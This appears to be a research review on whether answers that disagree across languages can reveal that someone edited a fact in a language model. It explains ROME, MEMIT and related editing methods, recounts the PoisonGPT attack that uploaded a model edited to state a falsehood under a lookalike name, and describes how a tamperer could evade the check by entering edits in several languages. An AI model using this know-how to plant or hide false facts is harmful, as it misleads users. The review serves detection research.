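# Cross-lingual inconsistency of factual edits as a signal of tampering

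## What editing a fact means, and why languages might reveal it

A large language model stores much of what it has learned about the world in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Some of this information is wrong or goes out of date. Retraining a large model to correct a few facts is far too expensive, so since about 2020 researchers have been developing knowledge editing, which makes targeted changes so that a model gives a new answer to one factual question. The same methods can plant a falsehood. An editor usually works in one language, most often English, and the edited model often still gives its old answer when asked the question in another language.

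That mismatch suggests testing for tampering by asking the same question in several languages and checking whether the answers agree. No published study appears to have tried this as a tampering detector, so the evidence for and against it comes from experiments that researchers ran for other reasons.

### A fact, an edit and four ways to make one

The editing literature represents a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. For example, the subject could be the Eiffel Tower, the relation "is in the city of" and the object Paris. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" to elicit the object from a model. An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object. If someone uses English to change the object from Paris to Rome, Paris is the original answer, Rome is the edited answer and English is the edit language. The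 test languages will be German, Hindi and Chinese.

Locate-then-edit methods change a few of the model's own weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best known, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They based it on an experiment about where a model recalls facts. They ran each factual prompt three times: once normally, once with noise added to the subject's name so that the model tended to lose the answer, and once with the noise but with a single internal state restored to its value from the normal run. The states that best restored the answer included a group in the middle layers, at the last token (word piece) of the subject's name, where most of the effect came from the layers' feed-forward parts.

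ROME treats one such layer as a lookup table. The key is a pattern of activity that represents the subject, and it retrieves the value, another pattern that carries the subject's properties. To get the key, ROME averages the layer's activity over short texts ending in "Eiffel Tower". It then searches for a value that makes "Rome" the likely continuation, and changes one weight matrix so that the key retrieves the new value with as little disturbance as possible to everything else. MEMIT extends this to thousands of facts at once, and AlphaEdit adds a constraint meant to protect existing knowledge. In the Eiffel Tower example, the key and the value both come from English text. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) caution in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* that the layer where these methods write may not be the layer where the model stores the fact.

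Learned editors such as MEND compute the weight change differently. Ordinary finetuning on "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would produce a gradient, a direction in which to nudge the weights. MEND passes that gradient through a small auxiliary network, which its developers have trained beforehand to turn raw gradients into narrower edits. Training this network takes work, but the edits are then quick. According to Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) in *Position*, MEND edits ten facts in LLaMA-7B in under 7 seconds, while MEMIT takes almost 170 seconds.

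External-memory methods leave the original weights unchanged. SERAC stores edits and uses a classifier to estimate whether one of them applies to a new question. If one does, a separate model answers from the stored edit; otherwise, the original model answers. A Hindi question about the Eiffel Tower would then get "Rome" only if the classifier matched the Hindi wording to an English entry. In-context methods such as IKE are simpler. They put the new fact into the prompt with demonstrations of how to use it, and the change lasts only while that text is in the prompt.

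### What counts as a successful edit

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, set out the standard definition. Write f for the model before the edit and f′ for the model after it, x for a prompt and y′ for the edited answer. The edit has a scope: the prompts whose answers ought to change. Then

$$
f'(x) = \begin{cases} y' & \text{if } x \text{ is in scope} \\ f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is out of scope} \end{cases}
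$$

Three scores follow from this.

- Reliability, or efficacy, is the share of edits for which the model gives the edited answer to the very prompt used for the edit.
- Generality is the same share on rewordings of that prompt.
- Locality is the share of unrelated prompts on which the model answers exactly as it did before.

*UniEdit* (2025), a more recent benchmark, keeps the same trio.

Judged by meaning, a Hindi translation of the question is plainly in scope. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, counts prompts that differ in "syntax, morphology, genre, or even language" as equivalent. On that view, an edit is unfinished if the model still answers "Paris" in Hindi. But the common English benchmarks use only English rewordings, so a method can score close to 100% on generality without being tested in Hindi. A checker would try to exploit that gap by comparing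 answers across languages.

### Four possible replies in another language

Suppose the edit has worked in English, and a checker then asks in German, Hindi and Chinese where the Eiffel Tower is. The replies here are invented to show the range of possible answers.

In German the model answers *Rom*. The edit has transferred, so the model now gives the same false answer in both languages. In Hindi it still gives the original answer, Paris. In Chinese it might name a third city, say Lyon, or give no usable answer, such as a broken sentence or a paragraph about towers that never mentions a city.

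Only the Hindi reply gives the clean pattern a checker wants, with the edited answer in one language and the original answer in another. A reply of "Lyon" also shows that the languages disagree, but it doesn't reveal the model's original answer, and stray answers have many causes besides editing. *Breaking Boundaries* (2024), which tested English edits in several European languages, describes several types of error. One is bad translation. For example, a question about the original language of the band Faithless became, in French, a question about "the original language of the original". Another is trouble with names, such as "The Little Match Girl", a title that looks like a description. A checker who translates questions by machine will encounter both problems even in unedited models.

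Published scores often don't distinguish between these outcomes. Verma and colleagues count an edit as effective in a language when the edited answer has become more probable than the original one. In one of their clearer cases, they used AlphaEdit to edit facts in English in the model Llama-3.1-8B, and the edits were effective for 97% of facts in English, 90% in German, 59% in Hindi and 58% in Chinese. For the other 41% in Hindi, the edited answer did not become more probable than the original. If the edit changed "Paris" to "Rome", the model might still answer "Paris", but it might also answer "Lyon".

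### Why asking again in English does not help

Asking a model the same question several times, or in different words, can reveal that it is guessing, because guesses tend to vary. A successful edit is harder to catch this way. ROME searches for a value that makes the new object probable, and output probabilities for edited facts tend to go up, so repeated samples will mostly give the edited answer.

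Rewording the question would also mislead a checker who treats consistent answers as a sign of truth, because editing methods are designed to generalize to paraphrases. Meng and colleagues found that after ROME edits, the new object was more probable than the old one on 96.4% of paraphrased prompts in GPT-2 XL and 99.1% in GPT-J. This measure again compares only two answers, so it slightly overstates the method's success.

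Inconsistencies within English can also reveal an edit. Meng and colleagues point out that ROME edits work in one direction, so changing what follows "The Space Needle is" leaves the reversed sentence unchanged. Yao and colleagues found that ROME's edits to GPT-J carried over to reversed questions 46% of the time, and to questions one step of inference away, such as which country the Eiffel Tower stands in, 51% of the time. A checker could therefore look for contradictions in English alone, and might do quite well. But translation keeps the question the same, so the answers are directly comparable and nobody has to work out which neighbouring facts ought to have changed.

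### Who might tamper, and what a checker can see

The most likely tamperer is someone who takes an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, alters it and uploads the result. Youssef and colleagues describe a publisher who offers a model as an improved news summariser. The model may really be better at summarising but also contain a few edits. The researchers point out that sharing platforms don't verify that an uploaded model had only the training its publisher claims.

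In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin carried out such an attack. They used ROME to make GPT-J-6B name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, then uploaded it to the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of the real developer, EleutherAI. The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language, differed from the original's by 0.1%. This is limited evidence that such edits are hard to detect, because ToxiGen doesn't test factual knowledge and the company behind the demonstration was about to launch a tool for proving where models come from. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Models*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes the same tactic, and *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (2024) warns of misinformation spreading through such platforms.

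An employee with access to the weights could also edit a proprietary model. Someone who intercepts a user's prompts to a remote model could insert an in-context edit into them.

How hard these edits are to detect is less settled than the warnings suggest. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes malicious edits as hard to detect. In its tests, ROME raised the rate of target answers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22% to 99%, but the locality score for the same edits was 42%. If locality has its usual meaning here, many unrelated answers changed too, and a careful checker might notice those changes first. The cross-language test matters most for edits that change fewer unrelated answers.

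What a checker can do depends on access.

- With a chat window, the checker sees only text.
- With output probabilities, the checker can also see how strongly the model favours Rome over Paris in each language, including cases where Paris has come a close second.
- With the weights, the checker can read the model's internal states as it answers.
- With a reference model, a copy that the checker knows to be free of the suspected edit, the checker can put the English question to both and compare.

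Having a reference model removes most of the difficulty. If one model answers Paris and the other Rome, the checker doesn't need to ask in Hindi. But the checker may not have a suitable reference. The base model of a re-uploaded finetune may be public, but honest finetuning also changes answers and weights, so a difference between the two isn't clear evidence of an edit. The detectors in *Has this Fact been Edited?* use internal states and output probabilities, and the paper leaves the case of a checker with outputs alone to future work. The language test looks most useful for someone with only a chat window, because the model's Hindi answers could stand in for the missing reference model.

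### The argument and its premises

Put as an argument, the idea runs as follows. If a model gives one answer in English and a different one in other languages, someone has probably edited the fact, because:

1. Edits made in one language usually fail to transfer to others.
2. Unedited facts mostly get the same answer in every language.
3. The tamperer did not change the other languages too.

If premise 1 or premise 3 is false, the test misses edits. If premise 2 is false, it raises false alarms. False alarms could be the worse problem, because any model contains far more unedited facts than edited ones.

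Premise 1 has had support for some time. *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2023) found that existing methods had trouble transferring edits between English and Chinese. The figures from Verma and colleagues show the same problem for Hindi and Chinese but mostly not for German, so the choice of test language matters.

Premises 1 and 2 are also in tension. A model that kept one shared record of each fact would give the same answer in every language, but an edit to that record would show up in all of them. Separate records would confine the edit to one language, but they might differ from the start. The test needs a model whose separate records happen to match because its training text taught it "Paris" in each language independently. Such a model is plausible. Verma and colleagues cite work by Ifergan and colleagues, who found that consistent answers across languages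 do not necessarily imply shared representations. The test depends on how often the records match, which has to be measured.

Premise 3 depends on how much effort the tamperer makes, and covering a second language seems to take little. Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026), in *CLM-Bench*, edited about a thousand facts into Llama-3-8B with MEMIT. English edits scored 75% for reliability in English and 44% in Chinese. When they entered each fact in both languages, the scores were 73% in English and 63% in Chinese, and the Chinese score was no worse than when editing in Chinese alone. Doing this requires only a translated prompt. Other methods are designed to spread an edit from a single language. *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025) reports 95% reliability in English for edits made in Chinese, compared with 46% for ROME. A tamperer who has thought about cross-language checks can probably defeat one in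 the languages the checker is most likely to try, but a check may still catch a tamperer who hasn't thought about it or who copies a ready-made English script.

### An edited fact need not be a false one

If all three premises hold and the test flags a fact, someone has changed it, but they may have been right to do so. Hu and colleagues give the example of updating the Prime Minister of the UK in English. If the update fails to reach Chinese, the model names the current Prime Minister in English and a former one in Chinese. This is the same pattern as in the Eiffel Tower example, except that the edited answer is true and the original one is out of date. So the cue could show at most that a fact was changed, not whether the new answer is false or what the editor intended.

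A disagreement between two languages also doesn't reveal which of them holds the edit. If a model puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome when asked in English and in Paris when asked in Hindi, the checker can tell which answer was edited only because everyone knows where the tower is. For an obscure drug interaction or a minor politician's voting record, the checker would have to look up the answer, and a checker with a good source could have checked the English answer against it without comparing languages. The test's practical use, if it has one, is to pick out the few questions worth looking up from many thousands.

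## Experiments that edit a fact in one language and ask in another

Since 2023, several research groups have edited facts into models in one language and then asked about them in another. They usually report a transfer score, which is how often the edited answer appears in the test language. The scores are low for many language pairs, as someone checking for tampering would hope. The true rates are probably even lower, because some common scoring rules give credit to unedited models. But a low transfer score doesn't mean that the model still gives its original answer in the test language, and these experiments rarely counted how often it does.

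### The first experiments

The earliest test on large generative models appears to be *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. It used 1,037 questions in English and Chinese, seven editing methods and four models of about 7 billion parameters each. It scored every answer by exact match, which requires the expected answer word for word, and by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping tokens.

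Measured transfer between languages depends heavily on the score used. After ROME edits in English, Chinese-LLaMA-Plus-7B got an F1 of 95 and an exact match rate of 88% on reworded English questions, but 27 and 7% on the Chinese versions. The Chinese F1 of 27 overstates the effect of the edit, since finetuning got 22 in Chinese while almost never producing the exact edited answer in either language. Across all four models, at most about 11% of the ROME and MEMIT edits made in English gave an exact match in Chinese.

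In-context edits transferred far better, presumably because the new fact is in the prompt and the model only has to translate it. With IKE, exact match in Chinese ranged from 70% to 99% after English edits. A cross-language check would therefore find little inconsistency if a tamperer inserted text into a user's prompt.

A second experiment, in *Cross-lingual Editing in Multilingual Language Models* (Beniwal, Nandagopan D and Singh, 2024), covered more languages with a simpler task. Models labelled statements as supported or refuted, and each edit flipped one label. The experiment used six languages and three multilingual models, all small by current standards. After MEND was used to edit the last layers of one model, mBERT, in English, the new label appeared 99% of the time in French and Spanish, 71% in Hindi, 64% in Bengali and 60% in Gujarati. Guessing between two labels would score about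 50%, so the Gujarati result may owe more to guessing than to the edit.

Wei, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *MLaKE*, found a similar divide. Edits carried over better among English, French and German than from those languages to Chinese or Japanese. Many edits also failed in the language they were made in. MEMIT edits to the model Vicuna-7B succeeded 61% of the time in English but only 4% of the time in Chinese. With Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the figures were 75% and 43%. To be useful, a transfer rate should cover only edits that worked in their original language, because a failed edit leaves nothing to detect.

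*Breaking Boundaries* compared English edits with edits made directly in the test language. ROME edits to Mistral-7B-Instruct in German, Spanish, Italian or French scored between 81% and 86% when tested in the same language. English edits scored between 47% and 57% when tested in those four languages. So roughly half of the English edits carried over to the other European languages, and a checker who compared English answers with French ones would miss many of those edits.

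The seemingly better results for a checker in Indian languages are misleading, because the model tested could hardly produce the edited answers in those languages at all. In this model, merged from Hindi, Tamil and Kannada specialists, English MEMIT edits scored 95% in English and at most 1% in the three Indian languages. But edits made in Hindi scored only 7% in Hindi, and edits made in Tamil or Kannada scored at most 1% in their own languages. The model may not have been able to produce the original answers in these languages either.

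In the same paper, ROME edits to OpenHathi, a Hindi model, scored 56% in Hindi when made in English but 2% when made in Hindi. MEMIT edits showed the opposite pattern, scoring 2% when made in English and 45% when made in Hindi. This reversal is hard to explain. The two methods are closely related, so it looks more like a problem with the experimental set-up than a fact about Hindi.

### Facts written first in Chinese

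Most of these test sets are translations of English questions, which favours facts familiar to English speakers and can produce unnatural wording. For CLM-Bench, Hu and colleagues instead had the language model DeepSeek-R1 write about 1,100 entries in Chinese, with English versions, across 24 fields such as Chinese literature and modern Chinese history. Human reviewers removed duplicates, wrong answers and poor translations, leaving 1,010 facts. One example changes the main economic form of medieval Europe from the manorial economy to industrial manufacturing.

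The researchers edited Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and a version of Llama 2 further trained on Chinese text. They used the locate-then-edit methods MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET, the last of which is designed to make more precise changes. In the main experiment, they entered 1,000 facts at once, either only in Chinese or only in English. They measured reliability by comparing the model's predicted tokens with those of the edited answer.

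| Model and method | Chinese edits, asked in Chinese | Chinese edits, asked in English | English edits, asked in Chinese | English edits, asked in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, MEMIT | 63.21% | 19.55% | 44.42% | 75.47% |
| Llama3-8B, PMET | 41.83% | 19.50% | 43.15% | 19.60% |
| Llama 2 Chinese, MEMIT | 13.23% | 30.27% | 39.79% | 71.42% |
| Llama 2 Chinese, PMET | 37.64% | 29.46% | 43.06% | 30.00% |
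| Qwen2-7B, MEMIT | 67.56% | 22.36% | 46.60% | 80.69% |
| Mistral-7B, MEMIT | 6.99% | 27.35% | 33.85% | 57.74% |

At face value, the first row means that English edits to Llama3-8B carry over to Chinese 44% of the time, while Chinese edits carry over to English about 20% of the time. Hu and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry between the languages, but much of the difference has a simpler explanation.

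### What an unedited model might score

PMET seems to have had almost no effect on Llama3-8B. The model scored about 19.5% in English and about 42% or 43% in Chinese, whether the edits were in English or Chinese. If the edits had worked, each score should have been higher when the edits were in that language. These figures are therefore probably close to what the model would have scored without any edits.

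An unedited model can score above zero because the original and edited answers often share tokens. If an edit changes "Tang dynasty" to "Song dynasty", a model that still answers "Tang dynasty" gets credit for "dynasty". Some answers may overlap more in Chinese than in English, which would explain why unedited models score higher in Chinese.

Measured against this floor, the MEMIT results show almost no transfer between languages. Chinese edits scored 19.55% in English, where the floor is about 19.5%, and English edits scored 44.42% in Chinese, where it is about 43%. The Chinese version of Llama 2 shows the same pattern. PMET's results suggest a floor of about 30% in English and 43% in Chinese, and MEMIT's cross-lingual scores were 30% and 40%.

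Two more of the paper's experiments support the same conclusion. When the researchers varied the number of MEMIT edits to Llama3-8B from 10 to 1,000, the English score for edits made in Chinese stayed between 19% and 21%, and the Chinese score for edits made in English stayed between 43% and 44%. Editing higher layers of Llama raised the English score for edits made in English to 85% but left their Chinese score at 44%. These cross-lingual scores probably don't measure the edits, since they barely changed with the number of edits or their success in the original language.

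This remains an inference, because Hu and colleagues don't report scores for the unedited models. Those scores would settle the question and be easy to obtain.

CLM-Bench is probably not the only test with this problem. *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* tests Chinese edits to Llama2-7b-chat with questions in eleven other languages. ROME scored between 33% and 45% in those languages, and FT-L, a finetuning baseline, scored between 34% and 43%. The two were never more than four points apart in any one language. In Chinese, however, ROME scored 73% and FT-L scored 55%. If ROME's scores in the other languages came mainly from transfer, its advantage in Chinese should have carried over to some extent.

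The floor also helps explain why the 58% that Verma and colleagues reported for Chinese is far more than CLM-Bench seems to support above its floor. Their measure compares only two answers, and the model may have had no clear preference for the original one in Chinese before the edit. The two studies also used different models and settings.

CLM-Bench has a separate transfer score, called "trans", which is even less useful for detection. The paper describes it as a comparison of Chinese and English accuracy. The published values match a simple ratio, the lower of the two reliability scores divided by the higher:

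$$
\text{trans} = \frac{\min(R_{zh}, R_{en})}{\max(R_{zh}, R_{en})}
$$

For Chinese AlphaEdit edits to Qwen2-7B, reliability was 16.91% in Chinese and 17.02% in English, which gives a trans score of 99.35%. The score is nearly perfect because the edits did about equally badly in both languages. It also compares two averages, so it would be high even if the edits had worked for different facts in each language.

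Scores far below the floor suggest that the model is damaged. After 1,000 edits made in Chinese with AlphaEdit, Llama3-8B scored 2% in Chinese and 4% in English. Its locality scores were about as low, meaning that almost all its answers to unrelated questions had changed, so testing in one language would be enough to show that something had happened to the model.

### Entering the fact in both languages

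Hu and colleagues also made mixed edits, entering each fact in Chinese and English in the same pass. With MEMIT on Llama3-8B, adding the second language barely lowered the score in the first. The mixed edits scored 63.21% in Chinese and 72.73% in English. Qwen2-7B gave a similar result, with 64% in Chinese and 82% in English.

To find out why, the researchers compared the weight changes that MEMIT made in one layer of Llama3-8B for the Chinese edits, Δ_zh, and for the English edits, Δ_en. Each change is a large matrix, which can be treated as a direction in a high-dimensional space. The cosine similarity of two such directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For Δ_zh and Δ_en, it was between 0.027 and 0.042. The sets of neurons that changed most in each language also had limited overlap.

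They then tested whether the change for mixed edits was simply the sum of the two, using the relative error

$$
\text{RelErr} = \frac{\lVert \Delta_{mix} - (\Delta_{zh} + \Delta_{en}) \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_{mix} \rVert}
$$

which would be 0 for a perfect sum. It was below 0.23 in every case, and the cosine similarity between the mixed change and the sum was above 0.976. In effect, a mixed edit is a Chinese edit and an English edit laid on top of each other.

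The measurements by Hu and colleagues don't quite establish their conclusion that the model keeps its knowledge in separate subspaces for each language. Two unrelated directions in a space of this size are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the low cosine would mean more beside a control, such as two English edits of the same fact in different words, but the paper reports none. The near-perfect sum is also less surprising because MEMIT calculates its change by solving one least-squares problem for all the facts together. If the keys for the two languages barely overlap, the solution will be roughly the sum of the changes for each language. The geometric measurements also cover only one layer of one model, edited with one method.

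The paper also illustrates edits that give the same fact one new answer in Chinese and a different one in English. A checker who compared the answers would see a mismatch, but neither answer would be the original.

Mixed editing doesn't always work. English AlphaEdit edits to Llama3-8B scored 65% in English on their own but only 20% as part of a mixed edit. Chinese MEMIT edits to Mistral-7B lowered its Chinese score to 7%, well below the 34% it scored after English edits, and the mixed edits were just as bad. Including a language in which a model is hard to edit could therefore create more evidence of tampering than it hides.

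### Edits as a probe of shared knowledge

Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, used edits to test whether a model that answers correctly in two languages uses one stored record of the fact or two. Asking questions can't settle this, because the answers would be the same either way, but an edit in one language can.

They collected about 35,000 facts in thirteen languages and seven scripts, including English, Russian, Hindi, Chinese, Hebrew and Arabic. Each fact had three wordings per language, such as "Bach was born in the city of". For each language, they chose 500 facts that the model already knew and edited the model to replace the correct answer with a false one of the same type, such as another city. They repeated this with ROME, MEMIT and finetuning on several 7-billion-parameter models. Answers had to match exactly, so partial token overlap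 didn't count.

Two measures matter here. Let K_a be the set of facts that the model answers correctly in language a before any edit. Consistency from a to b is the share of those facts that it also answers correctly in b:

$$
C(a,b) = \frac{|K_a \cap K_b|}{|K_a|}
$$

Sharing, SR(a,b), is the share of successful edits in language a for which the edited answer also appears in language b. It is a transfer rate restricted to facts that the model knew in language a.

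Script turned out to matter most. English ROME edits to Mistral-7B, an English-centred model, scored as follows:

- 66% across the English wordings;
- between 41% and 44% in French, Italian and Spanish;
- between 8% and 10% in Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian;
- 2% or less in Hindi, Bengali, Chinese, Japanese, Hebrew and Arabic.

The last group fits the suspicion that the transfer to Chinese in CLM-Bench comes mostly from token overlap. Edits in Bulgarian followed the same rule in the other direction, reaching Russian and Ukrainian more than half the time but English only 21% of the time. The three editing methods differed in how far their edits spread, but their results correlated at 0.87, so the pattern probably isn't specific to one method.

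Further training on a second language made only a modest difference to how often edits carried over between languages. A version of Mistral with extra training on Hebrew and English text was correct on far more facts in Hebrew than the original model, but only 6% of English edits carried over to Hebrew and 10% of Hebrew edits to English.

The most important finding for tampering is the gap between consistency and sharing. BLOOM-7B, a multilingual model, had the highest consistency between languages with different scripts, averaging 36%, while sharing between the same languages averaged 8.4%. In most of the models, languages such as Chinese, Japanese, Hebrew and Arabic agreed with each other fairly often, yet edits seldom passed between them. A cross-language check needs this combination of matching answers and separately stored facts.

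But the same figures imply a limit on how often the check could work. The correct original answer can survive in the test language only if the model knew it there before the edit. Of the facts that BLOOM knew in a language with another script, it knew about 36% in the test language too. Even if no edit transferred, at most about a third of edited facts would give a false answer in one language and the correct original in the other. The limit would be lower for the other models in the study. On average, four models knew 27.6% of the facts in the best language, and the mean across all thirteen languages was 11.8%. Newer and larger models know much more, which should raise the limit, but they may also share more between languages.

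Edits to countries, continents and musical instruments spread across languages more than edits to book authors, film directors or cities. Birth and death years also spread well, perhaps because many languages write them with the same digits. Some of the difference may be chance, because there are only a few continents and a model that guesses after an edit will sometimes guess the edited one. Even so, a checker might do better asking who wrote a book than asking which continent a country is in.

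### Whether the original answer survives

For a checker, the facts of interest are those that the model knew in both languages and that someone has successfully edited in one. For questions in the other language, let T be the share of edited answers (transfer), S the share of original answers (survival) and O the share of all other replies, so

$$
T + S + O = 1
$$

Most of the experiments estimate T. Subtracting T from 1 gives S + O, which is only an upper limit on survival. For example, English edits to Mistral-7B reach Chinese about 1% of the time, but the original answer may have survived in nearly all the other cases or in very few of them.

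The estimates of T also include facts that should be excluded. Ifergan and colleagues used only facts that the model could recall in the edit language, whether or not it could recall them in the test language. CLM-Bench averages over all its facts, including those for which the edit failed. Neither design shows how many facts had matching answers before the edit and conflicting answers after it.

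The true-or-false task that Beniwal and colleagues used comes closer to measuring whether the old fact survives in other languages. The task has only two labels, so whenever an edit fails to transfer, the model gives the old label. If 60% of edits transferred to Gujarati, the model gave the old label for the other 40%. But a model with no knowledge of these statements in Gujarati would also give the old label about half the time, so the 40% can't all be counted as cases where the old fact survived.

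Wei and colleagues seem to have come closest to directly counting how often the original answer survives an edit. For each combination of edit language and test language, they measured the proportion of responses that remained identical to the model's original output. They were investigating why edits transfer poorly, and they argue that the models encode knowledge in different languages with different parameters. Their measure misses cases where a model that used to answer "Paris" now answers "It is in Paris", and it includes wrong answers that the edit left unchanged. To adapt it for detection, researchers would need to compare the meaning of the answers and exclude facts on which the two languages disagreed before the edit.

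## Why an edit made in one language often misses the others

The reason edits fail to transfer affects which languages a checker should test in and which edits a test could catch. Verma and colleagues give the most detailed explanation, which they derived from the formulas that ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit use to change a model's weights. They edited facts in Llama-3.1-8B and in Google's smaller Gemma-3-4B, then tested both models in English, German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese.

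There is good evidence that an English edit has only a faint effect on a Hindi question. This effect reportedly points in a different direction from the change a Hindi edit would make, but it is less clear how much the direction matters.

### The results to explain

The table gives results for English edits to Llama-3.1-8B, using false facts from the CounterFact benchmark. Each percentage is the share of facts for which the edited answer was more probable than the original one after the edit. The shift is the average change in the natural logarithm of the ratio of the edited answer's probability to the original's. A shift of 0.7 roughly doubles that ratio.

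| Method and measure | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, edited answer preferred | 96.99% | 89.61% | 58.74% | 54.08% | 57.86% |
| AlphaEdit, average shift | 7.86 | 4.63 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| ROME, edited answer preferred | 50.78% | 72.62% | 49.61% | 46.70% | 33.59% |
| ROME, average shift | 0.24 | 0.38 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.20 |

The percentages measure how often the model prefers the false answer to the original, not how often it writes the false answer, and they are above zero even before an edit. In English, this starting point is low because CounterFact uses false answers that models rate as unlikely. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found that an unedited LLaMA3-8B preferred the false answer for 7.85% of facts. In Hindi, the starting point could be much higher, since a model that hasn't learned a fact in Hindi has little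 basis for preferring the original answer.

Llama may have preferred the false answer for about half of these facts in Hindi before anyone edited it. On average, AlphaEdit's English edits multiplied the ratio by about 2,600 in English and 100 in German, but by only 1.3 in Hindi. An increase that small probably didn't raise the share from around 8% to 59%. ROME hardly changed the Hindi ratio, and its Hindi score was still about 50%.

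This is uncertain, because an average can hide large shifts in both directions. That probably happened with ROME in English, where the score reached 51% with an average shift of only 0.24. Scores for the unedited model in each language would resolve this. If the unedited model scores near half in Hindi, English edits almost never reach Hindi, which helps a checker. But it also means that for many of these facts the model had no firm original answer in Hindi to contradict the edited one.

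In this experiment, MEMIT scored only 5% in English, the language of the edits, and on average it made the original answers more probable, so we can learn little from its results about transfer between languages. Fang and colleagues got 66% from MEMIT on LLaMA3 after 2,000 edits and 99% on GPT-J, so the low score is probably due to the settings that Verma and colleagues used.

### How the three methods write a fact

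All three methods treat part of a layer as a memory that maps keys to values. The layer's feed-forward part first turns the model's current state into a key, k, which in Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 14,336 numbers. It then multiplies the key by a weight matrix, W, to get a value, v, of 4,096 numbers:

$$
v = Wk
$$

Call the English key for "Eiffel Tower" k₁. Before the edit, it retrieves Wk₁, which leads the model towards "Paris". ROME searches for a value, v₁, that leads towards "Rome" instead. The difference between the two, r₁ = v₁ − Wk₁, is the residual: the change that the edit must make to the layer's output. ROME then adds this matrix to W:

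$$
\Delta W_{\text{ROME}} = r_1 \, \frac{k_1^\top C^{-1}}{k_1^\top C^{-1} k_1}
$$

Here ⊤ turns a column of numbers into a row, and C is the average of kk⊤ over the keys that ordinary text produces, so it shows which directions those keys use most. Its inverse, C⁻¹, shifts the edit away from those directions, where it would disturb many other facts. Multiplying the whole matrix by k₁ makes the fraction equal to 1 and leaves r₁, so the English key now retrieves exactly v₁. ROME's formula gives the change that achieves this while disturbing the other keys least.

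With thousands of facts, exact requirements can conflict. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes this as the main difference between the two methods: ROME requires an exact match, while MEMIT accepts the closest fit it can find for all the facts together. If K₁ has the keys as its columns and R₁ has the matching residuals, MEMIT's formula is

$$
\Delta W_{\text{MEMIT}} = R_1 K_1^\top \left( C + K_1 K_1^\top \right)^{-1}
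$$

In this formula, C includes a multiplier that sets how strongly to protect existing knowledge. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives 15,000 as a typical value. MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers (six in GPT-J). The first layer makes a sixth of the change, the next makes a fifth of what remains, and so on, so each layer contributes about equally.

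AlphaEdit adds a matrix P that restricts the edit to directions existing knowledge hardly uses. Fang and colleagues estimate those directions from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. For a first batch of edits, their formula is

$$
\Delta W_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = R_1 K_1^\top P \left( K_1 K_1^\top P + I \right)^{-1}
$$

where I is the identity matrix. Later batches get another term inside the brackets, K_pK_p⊤P, to protect the earlier edits, whose keys form K_p.

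Verma and colleagues simplify AlphaEdit to the MEMIT change multiplied by P, which isn't equivalent to the original formula. Multiplying a finished MEMIT change by P can leave the edit too weak, whereas the original formula optimizes the edit within the permitted directions. Their analysis of AlphaEdit may therefore be only approximate.

Their main argument doesn't depend on this difference, because every version of the formula has the English residuals on the left. Whatever question the model gets, a ROME edit can only add a scaled copy of r₁ to the layer's output, and MEMIT and AlphaEdit can only add mixtures of the residuals in R₁.

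### How much of the edit gets through

Suppose someone now asks about the Eiffel Tower in Hindi, which produces a different key, k₂. After the ROME edit, the layer's output is

$$
(W + \Delta W)\,k_2 = W k_2 + \alpha\, r_1, \qquad \alpha = \frac{k_1^\top C^{-1} k_2}{k_1^\top C^{-1} k_1}
$$

The propagation, α, measures how much of the English change reaches the Hindi question. If the two keys are identical, α is 1 and the full change arrives. If they have nothing in common in the directions that affect the edit, α is 0 and the layer responds to the Hindi question as it did before the edit. The old output, Wk₂, always remains in the sum, so the edit masks the original answer without deleting it.

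Propagation for German peaks at about 0.4 near layer 12 of Llama's 32 layers, while for Hindi and Urdu it stays below 0.08 in every layer. At layer 20, where Verma and colleagues made their ROME edits, it averaged 0.21 for German, 0.09 for Chinese, 0.03 for Hindi and 0.02 for Urdu. This fits the large gap between German and the other languages in AlphaEdit's results.

The formula also helps explain why edits carry over to rewordings in English. ROME takes its key from the end of the subject's name, so "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" gives nearly the same key as the prompt used for the edit. German spells many names as English does, but Hindi, Urdu and Chinese write them in other characters, so the tokens differ. This fits Ifergan and colleagues' finding that edits spread mostly among languages that share a script.

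Verma and colleagues give more weight to grammar. They suggest that Chinese keys are closer to English ones than Hindi keys are because English and Chinese usually put the verb before the object, while Hindi and Urdu put it at the end. But some of their results point to script. Hindi and Urdu have very similar grammar and different scripts, yet ROME's Hindi edits to Llama produced an average shift of 0.73 in Hindi and only 0.07 in Urdu. AlphaEdit's Hindi edits did carry over to Urdu, with shifts of 0.82 in Hindi and 0.71 in Urdu, so five languages aren't enough to settle the question.

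Editing many facts at once adds another problem, because the edit to one fact affects how the model handles questions about the others. Verma and colleagues found that with MEMIT, these stray effects were in total 4 to 5 times as strong as the intended ones in German, and 8 to 20 times as strong in Hindi and Urdu.

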